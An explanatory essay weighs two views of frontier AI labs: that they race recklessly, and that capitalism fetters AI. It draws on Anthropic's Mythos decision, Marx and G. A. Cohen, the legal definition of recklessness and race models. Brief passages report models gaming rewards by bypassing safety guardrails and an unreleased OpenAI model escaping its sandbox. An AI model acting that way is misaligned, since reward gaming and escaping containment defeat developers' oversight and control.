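# Are frontier AI labs racing recklessly, or is capitalism holding AI back? The record since 2022

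## What are the two diagnoses, and which companies do they concern?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. On 7 April 2026 one of them, Anthropic of San Francisco, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, gives this skill as the main reason for holding it back. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model, but only for cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing*, the scheme's web page, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic kept developing models for general sale, and two months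 later it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Someone worried about AI safety sees that Anthropic built a model it thought too dangerous to sell, and then kept building. A Marxist objects that the model could help fix software everywhere, but Anthropic lets only about fifty organisations use it. Anthropic says the people who defend software needed a head start on those who attack it.

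### The two diagnoses

According to the racing diagnosis, competition makes labs build and release powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe. The serious form of the charge is that labs race recklessly, meaning that they knowingly take a serious risk that they cannot justify, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. AI safety researchers and staff who have quit labs over safety make this charge most often. In September 2026, researchers told Huo that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*).

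People still inside the labs have begun to say similar things. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the labs can safely release their strongest internal models, that some want the companies to stop training new ones, and that some fear executives will choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous, and a fear about what executives might do is weaker evidence than a decision they have already made. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

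Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denies that competition matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his essay on how to slow AI down. OpenAI's leaders see more good in competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, though they also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

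The fettering diagnosis is that private ownership slows AI down, directs it to the wrong ends, or keeps it from people who could use it well. The idea descends from Karl Marx, who argued that the way a society owns its tools and knowledge can come to hold back their growth. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, applied it to AI in *AI development and the contradictions of capitalism* (2026). It argues that AI may be the greatest advance in productive power in history, but that the profit system cannot absorb it. In its account, data centres that earn too little will leave their owners with worthless assets and the debts that paid for them, while successful AI will ruin the firms it undercuts and then their lenders.

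Most of that is a forecast of financial crisis. It does not yet show that capitalism is holding AI back, which would require evidence that AI advances more slowly, or serves fewer people, than it would under other owners.

Left accelerationists, who want technology advanced beyond what capitalism allows, also belong in this camp. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*, written in the early 2010s, Williams and Srnicek called for a modernity that neoliberalism is "inherently unable to generate". The movement has since faded, which a critic in the art and theory journal e-flux (2025) attributed partly to an uncritical love of technology.

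Marxists disagree about whether "holding back" AI is the right complaint against capitalism. Links' *AI, Marxism & productive forces* discusses the Japanese Marxist Kohei Saito's objection to comrades who treat machinery built under capitalism as a neutral instrument that workers could take over. The same worry recurs in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. The Communist Party USA takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously, but its *Nationalization* rejects state ownership as the answer.

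A large part of the left doubts that AI has much potential for capitalism to hold back. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects statements from The Nation, The New Republic, n+1 and others that chatbots merely predict the next word. Anyone who believes that has little reason to complain that capitalism is wasting the technology. So despite its pedigree, the fettering diagnosis has few advocates who apply it to AI in detail, and some of the strongest evidence for it comes from non-Marxists.

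### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its business now operates as OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit foundation keeps some powers over the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the nonprofit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety and security decisions. Microsoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank are among OpenAI's largest backers.

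Anthropic makes Claude. According to *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they believed OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation, and its shares now trade on the Nasdaq. Amazon has invested in the company and is a major supplier of the computing that Claude runs on. Google has also invested, although it competes with Anthropic.

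Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs its own AI lab. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes. Alphabet and Meta can both pay for AI out of advertising profits. xAI makes the Grok models and belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large advertising business to fund them. Stratechery puts their combined losses from building leading models at tens of billions of dollars. It adds that open-source developers, mainly Chinese, soon copy much of what the two companies release and offer it for free. The best known of the Chinese developers is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

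### How a lab makes and sells a model

Labs first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic pretrained Mythos Preview on public websites, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Most American labs keep the weights of their best models private, while makers of open-weight models let anyone download them.

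The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards it for passing tests, making the successful behaviour more likely. Mills calls this one of the techniques behind the rapid gains in ability, but also a source of danger. A capable model gets better at gaming the reward, which can include bypassing safety guardrails when that earns a higher score.

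During training, Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at different stages and tests several of them, including a version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of the worst a malicious user could do with the model. Outside groups, including government bodies, run their own tests. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. That internal use started on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The date matters because a model can write code, assist research or cause an accident inside a lab long before outsiders know it exists.

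The lab then decides whether to release the model, usually by consulting its safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary, and the company adopted the third version in February 2026. A lab normally publishes the system card when it releases the model.

Customers mainly use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, free or by subscription, or through a programming interface, which lets their own software send text to the model and is billed by the token. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of Glasswing participants' use of Mythos Preview with credits. Beyond that, they paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They could buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscriptions are far cheaper than paying by the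 token. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys about $8,000 worth of Claude, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's coding tool. According to Stratechery, the labs probably accept this partly because records of real use help them train better models.

Release is also a matter of degree. A lab can open a model to its staff, chosen partners, approved customers or everyone, and it can limit which requests the model answers. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5 at its launch, but it passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

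### Turning points, November 2022 to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking labs to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, an episode that The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, joint heads of OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, leave the company.
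- January 2025: DeepSeek's low-cost chatbot jolts American AI companies and their investors.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring as a public benefit corporation.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use.
- 12 June 2026: The US government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline.
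- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration approves, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported.
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses frontier training after an unreleased model escapes its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
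- September 2026: Altman raises the idea of a joint pause with rival labs at a staff meeting.
- November 2026: Amodei proposes laws to limit the speed of AI development, and OpenAI proposes shared safety standards.

### Why look at conduct separately?

Lab leaders often talk about the dangers of AI, but this has not made their motives clearer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, described to Transformer how they look to a newcomer. The newcomer hears chief executives say their technology might destroy the world, sees them build it anyway, and concludes that they are either psychopaths or don't believe what they say.

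Amodei has another explanation, which he calls the race to the top: a lab that leads the field and behaves well attracts the best researchers, and competitors then copy its practices to win them back. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, but says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission.

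That last claim is much more useful than general statements of principle because outsiders can check it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argues that OpenAI's principles also support its business decisions. Stratechery considers Anthropic's leaders entirely sincere, but observes that every policy change their sincerity produces is also good for business. If that is right, knowing whether executives are sincere would settle very little. Release dates, test periods, spending and lists of permitted users are better evidence, especially where safety and profit conflicted.

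Even a company's conduct can be ambiguous. In September 2026, while OpenAI was considering slowing down for safety reasons, it also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If OpenAI had slowed down that month, an outsider could have attributed it to either caution or a shortage of chips.

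The Mythos decision has the same problem. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant disputed that this proved the policy had failed to control the release. The participant suggested that a specific danger, rather than the model's general capability, may have called for a limited release.

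The two diagnoses also concern different parts of the same event, so both could be true. The racing charge concerns the decision to build Mythos and press on with its successors, and it holds only if pressure from a close rival led Anthropic to take a risk it could not justify. The fettering charge concerns the people who had to do without the model. To support it, a critic has to describe a workable arrangement that would have put Mythos to better use, but a model that can break into most of the world's computers is hard to distribute freely.

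## What does it mean to say that capitalism fetters AI?

The word "fetters" comes from Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, where he summarized what he called the guiding principle of his studies.

Marx used "productive forces" to mean the tools, machines, knowledge and labour power a society produces with. "Relations of production" determine who owns and controls those forces. Marx held that each stage in the growth of the productive forces has relations of production that suit it and, for a time, help the forces grow. Later the relations get in the way: "From forms of development of the productive forces these relations turn into their fetters." He thought an era of social revolution then follows, in which law, politics and ideas change along with ownership.

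Marx and Engels had used the word before, in a passage of *The German Ideology* that Links quotes. They thought private property now hampered modern industry, just as guild rules that protected small masters had hampered the larger workshops that came later.

Marx also writes in the preface that no social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that better relations of production cannot take over until the old society has produced the material conditions for them. So he expected capitalism to push technology a very long way, and a capitalist economy that builds AI very quickly does not refute him. It is hard to see what would refute him, since a defender can always reply that capitalism still has some room left. Marx also doesn't say how slow development must be before it counts as fettered. Derek Sayer (1987) points out that the preface doesn't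 define productive forces either, and Marxists are still arguing over that omission.

### Slower than what?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen did the most to make the idea precise. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he defended the view that societies rise and fall according to how well they promote the growth of productive power. He returned to the subject ten years later in "Fettering", a chapter of *History, Labour and Freedom*. According to Joshua Cohen's critical essay *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, G. A. Cohen wanted a meaning of "fetter" that would make believable Marx's predictions that class societies end up fettering their productive forces and that revolution follows when they do.

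On the simplest reading, absolute stagnation, relations of production become fetters only when productive forces stop growing altogether. By that standard capitalism does not fetter AI, because nobody thinks that AI has stopped improving. G. A. Cohen rejected this reading in favor of relative inferiority, under which relations of production fetter the productive forces when those forces do worse than they would under some other feasible relations. A technology can then be fettered even while it is growing quickly.

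"Doing worse" can mean growing more slowly, which is development fettering. If labs keep their training methods secret and their competitors spend months rediscovering them, the whole field may advance more slowly than it could. "Doing worse" can also mean that people leave what they already have idle, restrict it or use it badly, which is use fettering. Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate, since only about fifty organisations could run it. G. A. Cohen thought people notice this sort of waste more easily than a disappointing rate of growth. Unemployed workers can see a closed factory, but not the inventions that another system would have produced by now. This difference matters if fettering is supposed to make people rebel.

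Wider use of a technology can also conflict with its development. A patent stops most people from using an invention for some years, and the inventor's profit from that period is meant to pay for the next invention. A lab that keeps its weights private and charges for every token can defend itself in the same way, by arguing that fewer people use the current model but their payments help to train later ones. A critic who counts only the people shut out therefore ignores the effect on development.

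A New York Review of Books article on the social theorist Jon Elster describes his attack on the claim that economic systems take hold and prosper only so far as they improve the "use and/or development" of productive forces. For Elster, such claims explain nothing until someone shows how people's choices bring the result about. A new system could make better use of machines without anyone having a reason to fight for it or the power to win.

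Other Marxists had similar doubts. Chibber (2011), in *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory of history*, describes how the historian Robert Brenner attributed the end of European feudalism to the struggle between lords and peasants, whose outcome was not fixed in advance, and hardly at all to what technology required.

Elster's objection is a good one against Marx's theory of revolution, but it is much weaker against the claim about AI. That claim depends only on the comparison, so someone can hold that private ownership fetters AI without predicting that anybody will do anything about it.

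### A faster system can still be a fetter

G. A. Cohen handled the conflict between use and development by asking how much productive power people actually use. This approach, called net fettering, multiplies the level of the productive forces by the degree to which people use them.

Suppose that under capitalism a technology reaches a level of 120, but people use only half of it. The productive power in use is 120 × 0.5 = 60. Under a different system the technology reaches only 100, but people use 70 per cent of it, which gives 100 × 0.7 = 70. Capitalism has produced the better technology but still fetters it, because people get less out of it than they could. These numbers are invented and illustrate only that the speed of AI progress cannot by itself settle whether capitalism fetters AI.

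Small changes reverse the result. If the slower system reached only 85, it would deliver 59.5, slightly less than capitalism. Time matters too. Suppose the level grows by 10 per cent a year under capitalism and 5 per cent under the alternative, while the share in use stays constant in both.

| Year | In use under capitalism | In use under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
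| 2 | 72.6 | 77.2 |
| 3 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85.1 |

Capitalism could fetter AI for three years and then be ahead of an alternative system in the fourth. G. A. Cohen's formula was that the "trajectory of output levels" should be as high as possible, which leaves open how to compare two trajectories that cross. One answer is to give later gains less weight than earlier ones. Joshua Cohen mentions the problem of choosing that discount but sets it aside.

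Joshua Cohen puts more weight on the question of what output should measure. G. A. Cohen had suggested that it might have to mean something richer than national income, closer to a standard of living, but that leaves open whose standard of living counts. An AI system could raise average income while ruining translators and illustrators. The society with the largest total may not be the one whose poorest members are best off. Another standard requires only that a society reach the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but a great many very different societies could meet it. Joshua Cohen concludes that the theory has little definite content without a choice among these standards. Anyone who says that capitalism is "wasting" AI likewise needs to say what AI should be used for and who should benefit.

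### Is the alternative feasible?

The example depends on the 100 and the 70. The comparison is meaningful only if different owners could actually build nearly as good a model, and share it much more widely, with the chips, researchers and money available.

Marx's preface contains a condition of this kind, since new relations have to wait for their material conditions. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) applies it to the Soviet Union. Following Cohen, the article argues that the Soviet collapse, which critics treat as a refutation of Marxism, confirmed a central tenet of the theory, that which form of society is possible depends on how far the productive forces have developed. That is a fair reading of Marx, but if every failed alternative shows only that conditions were not ripe, no failure can count against the theory, and a critic of today's labs has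 to explain why conditions are ripe now.

A critic who says capitalism fetters AI has to say who would pay for training runs under another system, and who would decide when a model is safe to release. Several kinds of owner other than private companies already exist, and their record is better evidence of how an alternative would work than a theoretical proposal is.

The critic also has to show that ownership caused the shortfall. A US government order, for instance, led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. A Marxist can answer that law and government rest on the economic structure, as the preface says. But if everything a government does in a capitalist country counts as capitalism, so would a law forcing labs to share their models, and "capitalism" would no longer refer to anything one could change.

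A further difficulty for development fettering comes from within Marxism. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*, accepts that technology has tended to improve throughout history, but she finds an unavoidable compulsion to keep improving it only in capitalism, where firms have to cut labour costs to survive competition. If she is right, capitalism is the system one would least expect to be slow at building AI, and people worried about safety do complain that the frontier labs go too fast. Development fettering is still possible, since competitors may duplicate each other's work or neglect research that nobody can sell, but the burden of proof falls on those who allege it.

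### Fast, but in which direction?

Many critics have concluded that speed is the wrong thing to argue about. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek did so in their 2013 accelerationist manifesto, arguing that capitalism had begun to constrain technology, or at least to direct it towards "needlessly narrow ends". They cited patent wars, companies' attempts to monopolise ideas, and the slightly better consumer gadgets people got instead of the space travel they had once expected.

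The British philosopher Nick Land had developed a pro-capitalist version of accelerationism in the 1990s. He welcomed capitalism as a force that would carry technology beyond human control. Williams and Srnicek replied that he had confused speed with acceleration, because a society can move very fast within limits that capital sets and never question them. They wanted to take over the existing machinery and use it for common purposes rather than smash it, and they later called for full automation so that people could work less.

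G. A. Cohen had given a tighter argument for a similar conclusion in a 1978 book chapter, which Crooked Timber's *G.A. Cohen on the output bias* (2024) discusses. Suppose a new machine doubles what a worker produces in an hour. The firm could make the same amount in half the time, or twice the amount in the same time. Workers might well prefer the first, but competing firms have an ongoing reason to choose the second, since they can sell extra output but not their employees' leisure. So capitalism tends to produce more goods rather than more free time, even in a society rich enough to prefer the time.

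There is some evidence of this bias. Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, notes that the time people spend in paid work has barely changed in fifty years, although technology has improved enormously. He adds that earlier cuts in the working week came from workers' struggles. A defender of markets would say that people were free to work less and chose more money instead. The bias also concerns what society does with AI's productivity, which the labs only partly decide.

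The same argument can be made about safety instead of leisure. A lab that delays a model to study how it fails bears the full cost in lost sales, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit. Each lab therefore does less of this work than all of them together would want. This arguably counts as fettering, because Marx's productive forces include knowledge, and people need to know how to control a powerful model before they can make much use of it. Using the invented numbers again, if hurrying raises the level of AI from 100 to 120 but the missing safeguards cut the share that people dare to use from 70 per cent to 50, productive power in use falls from 70 to 60. On this version of the argument, the race itself is the fetter, and the claim that labs are racing recklessly is much closer to the claim that capitalism is holding AI back than supporters of either suppose.

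### Marxists on AI

Few Marxists have explicitly applied the thesis to AI. Villarreal, in the magazine *Cosmonaut*, comes closest to a claim of use fettering. He imagines machines that can do any work a human can, and guesses that they might arrive by 2040. He argues that capitalist firms would keep them obedient and only as creative as their narrow tasks required, because a machine with its own aims might take part in class struggle. That would suppress abilities that a cooperative could use. In a socialist enterprise, the machines could pass on what they learned at the bottom of the organisation and help plan production.

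He also predicts some development fettering. Once general-purpose machine labour is cheap, firms will buy more of it and neglect to invest in better specialised equipment.

All this is a forecast, and the restrictions that labs have imposed so far look different. The limits on what Fable 5 will answer, for example, have little to do with keeping a workforce docile. Someone worried about safety would also object that machines with their own aspirations are exactly what people should fear. Villarreal answers that makers can shape a machine's values directly, as no one can with a human, and that machines which take part in ordinary life will learn what harm their work does. But some models bypass their guardrails to earn a higher reward, which gives reason to doubt this answer.

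Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture to a Marxist conference in London, focuses more on where machines come from. He starts from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who observed that dividing a job into simple steps suggests tools for each step, and that joining the tools makes a machine. On this account, the organisation of work comes first and the machine copies it. AI models do the same on a vast scale by imitating patterns in the work and language of millions of people. Pasquinelli says the machine could embody different social relations under another mode of production.

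He also argues that AI tends towards monopoly, that monopolies earn high rents, and that the lack of competition breeds stagnation, which sounds like development fettering. He cites "model collapse", the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of other models, as a further limit, and claims that the social order of AI is already in decline. These arguments have held up poorly. Five months after the lecture, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it had trained partly on other models' text and which showed little sign of decline. The field also doesn't look much like a monopoly yet, since several American companies and many Chinese developers are competing in it.

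In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff reject the hopeful version of the thesis, the left accelerationist expectation that automation will outgrow capitalism. They take seriously the opposite possibility, that capital uses AI to free itself from its dependence on human workers. In that case, developing AI further would strengthen capital, and socialists would have little reason to demand that AI be "unfettered".

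Jacobin's 2026 essay *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* argues that almost complete automation would push the rate of profit towards zero, and that capitalists who expect no return stop investing. Marx divides a firm's capital into constant capital, *c*, which pays for machines and materials, and variable capital, *v*, which pays for labour. He holds that only labour creates surplus value, *s*, and defines the rate of profit as *s*/(*c* + *v*). If a firm spends 80 on machines and 20 on wages, and extracts surplus value equal to the wages, its rate of profit is 20 per cent. If it automates until it spends 95 on machines and 5 on wages, and still extracts surplus value equal to the wages, the rate falls to 5 per cent.

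If they stopped while better machines were still possible, that would be a pure case of development fettering. But the argument depends entirely on the labour theory of value, which most economists reject. It also concerns an economy that AI has already transformed, so we can learn little from it about how the labs behave before that point.

These writers make related claims. Villarreal describes idle abilities, Pasquinelli a machine that could have been different, and the *Jacobin* essay a failure of investment, but none of them bases the argument on Marx's word "fetter." Michael Pröbsting does use it in his article for Links, where he says that capitalist relations increasingly become a fetter on the productive forces and presents AI as an example of the result. But he is writing about capitalism as a whole, and he does not examine any lab or compare its conduct with what another owner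 would have done.

### Is the technology neutral?

Pröbsting also shares Saito's objection to treating capitalist machinery as neutral. That objection challenges the idea of fetters, because the word suggests that productive forces have a natural direction and that bad ownership merely delays them. Pröbsting finds this view in a 1938 essay by Stalin, in which relations of production do little more than speed up or slow down the productive forces. He instead compares the productive forces to a plant in a box, which may stop growing, grow sideways or die back. He thinks, for example, that oil companies suppressed alternatives to petrol cars for decades, and that manufacturers avoid long-lasting light bulbs because those would earn them less.

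Under such conditions, productive forces can become destructive, and AI is his latest example. As a warning, he cites the 2023 statement in which leading AI experts compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A Marxist can therefore share the safety researchers' fears for different reasons, and may not want to remove any constraints on AI.

Evgeny Morozov applies the objection to the product itself in The Ideas Letter. He argues that a large language model is shaped by the companies that built it, which scraped text cheaply from the web, trained the model to favour fluent and plausible answers, and charge for access by usage. Even the chat window was a product decision, meant to encourage particular habits and attachments. A socialist government that nationalised such a model would inherit all of this. Morozov is criticising the economist Aaron Benanav, who wants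 democratic investment boards to set an economy's goals and firms to carry them out. Morozov doubts that the goals for AI can be set in advance, since people's ideas of friendship, teaching or authorship change as they use it, and the boards would be judging the technology by values it had helped to form.

Some historical evidence supports the objection. Morozov cites David Noble's finding that when factory owners could choose between several ways of automating, they repeatedly chose those that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when these were less efficient. Pasquinelli reports a similar argument about British cotton mills, which switched from water to steam although steam was neither cheaper nor more productive. Steam suited owners who were competing with each other and in conflict with their workers, partly because it let them build near towns.

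Yet these cases can also count as fettering. If owners pass over a more efficient machine because it would give workers too much control, people produce less than they could have, which is fettering by G. A. Cohen's definition. Marx and Engels also saw no conflict between fettering the productive forces and developing them in one direction. In the passage on the guilds, they call private property a fetter and then say that it gives the productive forces "a one-sided development only". The most useful idea for this reply comes from Morozov himself, who takes it from the philosopher Bolívar Echeverría. Echeverría held that every technology could develop in many ways, and that capitalism steers it towards the one that yields profit, while a different society could recover the others. So the comparison has to include machines that nobody has built, as well as better uses of the ones we have.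 Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, a Marxist essay from 2026, draws the practical conclusion that the forces and relations of production "must be revolutionized together".

This is a good reply, but it makes the thesis much harder to test. The levels of 120 and 100 were amounts of the same thing. If another society would build a different kind of AI, there is no common scale, and the critic has to argue that the other kind is better. Feasibility is also harder to show. Morozov suggests that cities might run open models trained on local documents, or that artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages, but he admits nobody can know beforehand what such experiments would produce.

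This difficulty affects some claims more than others. A security flaw in a hospital's software is the same no matter who owns the model that finds it, so a critic can argue that Anthropic shared Mythos too narrowly without a theory of what AI would be like under socialism. It is harder to show that capitalism has deprived people of a chatbot that would make them less lonely or better informed, because someone would first have to build that chatbot.

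## What would make competition a reckless race, and how can the two diagnoses be told apart?

To show that the frontier labs are racing recklessly, a critic has to define recklessness and give a reason to think that competition produces it. Quick releases and open rivalry aren't enough, because a company can hurry without having a rival, and rivals can compete without endangering anyone. Drug companies race to sell the same kind of medicine, but regulators make each of them run trials first. A lab with no competitors could still be reckless if its founders wanted to build advanced AI so badly that they skipped the tests.

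### What counts as reckless?

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state laws, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. State legislators have followed this definition closely, for example in Illinois's *720 ILCS 5/4-6*.

Recklessness differs from knowingly causing harm and from negligence in what the person knew. Someone who is practically certain of causing harm acts knowingly, while someone who should have noticed a risk but didn't is negligent. If a lab's managers sincerely and wrongly believe that their model is safe, they may be negligent, but they aren't reckless.

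Even a very large risk can be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reprints an example from the code's chief drafter, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer option. The drafter conceded that no wording can settle such cases. A jury has to weigh the size of the risk, the person's aim and what they knew, and then decide whether to condemn them.

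A critic who accuses a lab of reckless racing therefore has to show, about a particular decision:

- that the risk was serious;
- that the people who made the decision knew about it;
- that they went ahead without the precautions a careful developer would have taken;
- that nothing they hoped to achieve justified this, given their other options;
- that they did it because a rival might otherwise have got ahead.

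Conduct can be legally reckless even without a rival. If a lab took a foolish risk out of vanity or bad management, competition wouldn't be to blame.

General alarm about AI doesn't prove that managers knew of a particular danger. Sam Altman and the heads of other leading labs signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so they can hardly claim to have been unaware of the subject. But their signatures don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew a given model was dangerous and released it anyway. Internal warnings and test results would be much better evidence of that.

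Experts think the risk is serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons along the way. The panel put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 per cent if nobody took new precautions. That figure is an average of opinions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than extinction. With practical precautions, the estimate fell to 10 per cent or less. If the panel is right, a good part of the danger is avoidable, which makes the risk harder to justify.

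The labs' best defence resembles the surgeon's. The labs argue that others will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company leads. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon's patient stands to benefit and has normally consented, while most people exposed to AI have not consented. The defence also depends on what rivals would do if one lab slowed down, which is a problem in game theory.

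### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, so taking more precautions lowers a team's score. The AI then works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

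The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

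Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is enmity, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, so it also has an expected loss of ε/*n*. Safety settles where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower this level.

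Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
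| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is generally more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, so it takes few when the lead is narrow. By this reasoning, the danger is greatest when several labs are nearly level and can see each other's test scores. But if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and they seldom beat many rivals.

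Labs in this model choose once and can't make agreements, so it doesn't follow that real labs should hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and share a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. They may race for ever when the risk is low, but when it is moderate they may either race or settle into pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Each firm has a reason to hold back because it fears that the other would respond by racing. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because a firm can't respond to cheating it doesn't see.

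In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements could mean that they are caught in a race they would like to leave, or that they want to look responsible while they carry on.

### Two labs and a shortcut

A simplified version of the 2013 game makes it easier to see when competition turns dangerous. Two equally capable labs each choose between full safety, scored as 1, and a shortcut that lowers safety to 0.8. If only one lab takes the shortcut, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

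With enmity at 0.6, a lab whose rival succeeds gets 0.4. If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If both take the shortcut, there is a one in five chance of disaster, and the average falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| Enmity | Both careful | Taking the shortcut alone | Both take the shortcut | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
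| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

At 0.6, a lab does better by taking the shortcut whatever its rival does. It gets 0.80 instead of 0.70 if the rival doesn't take the shortcut, and 0.56 instead of 0.32 if the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs take the shortcut and get 0.56 each, although each would get 0.70 if neither took it.

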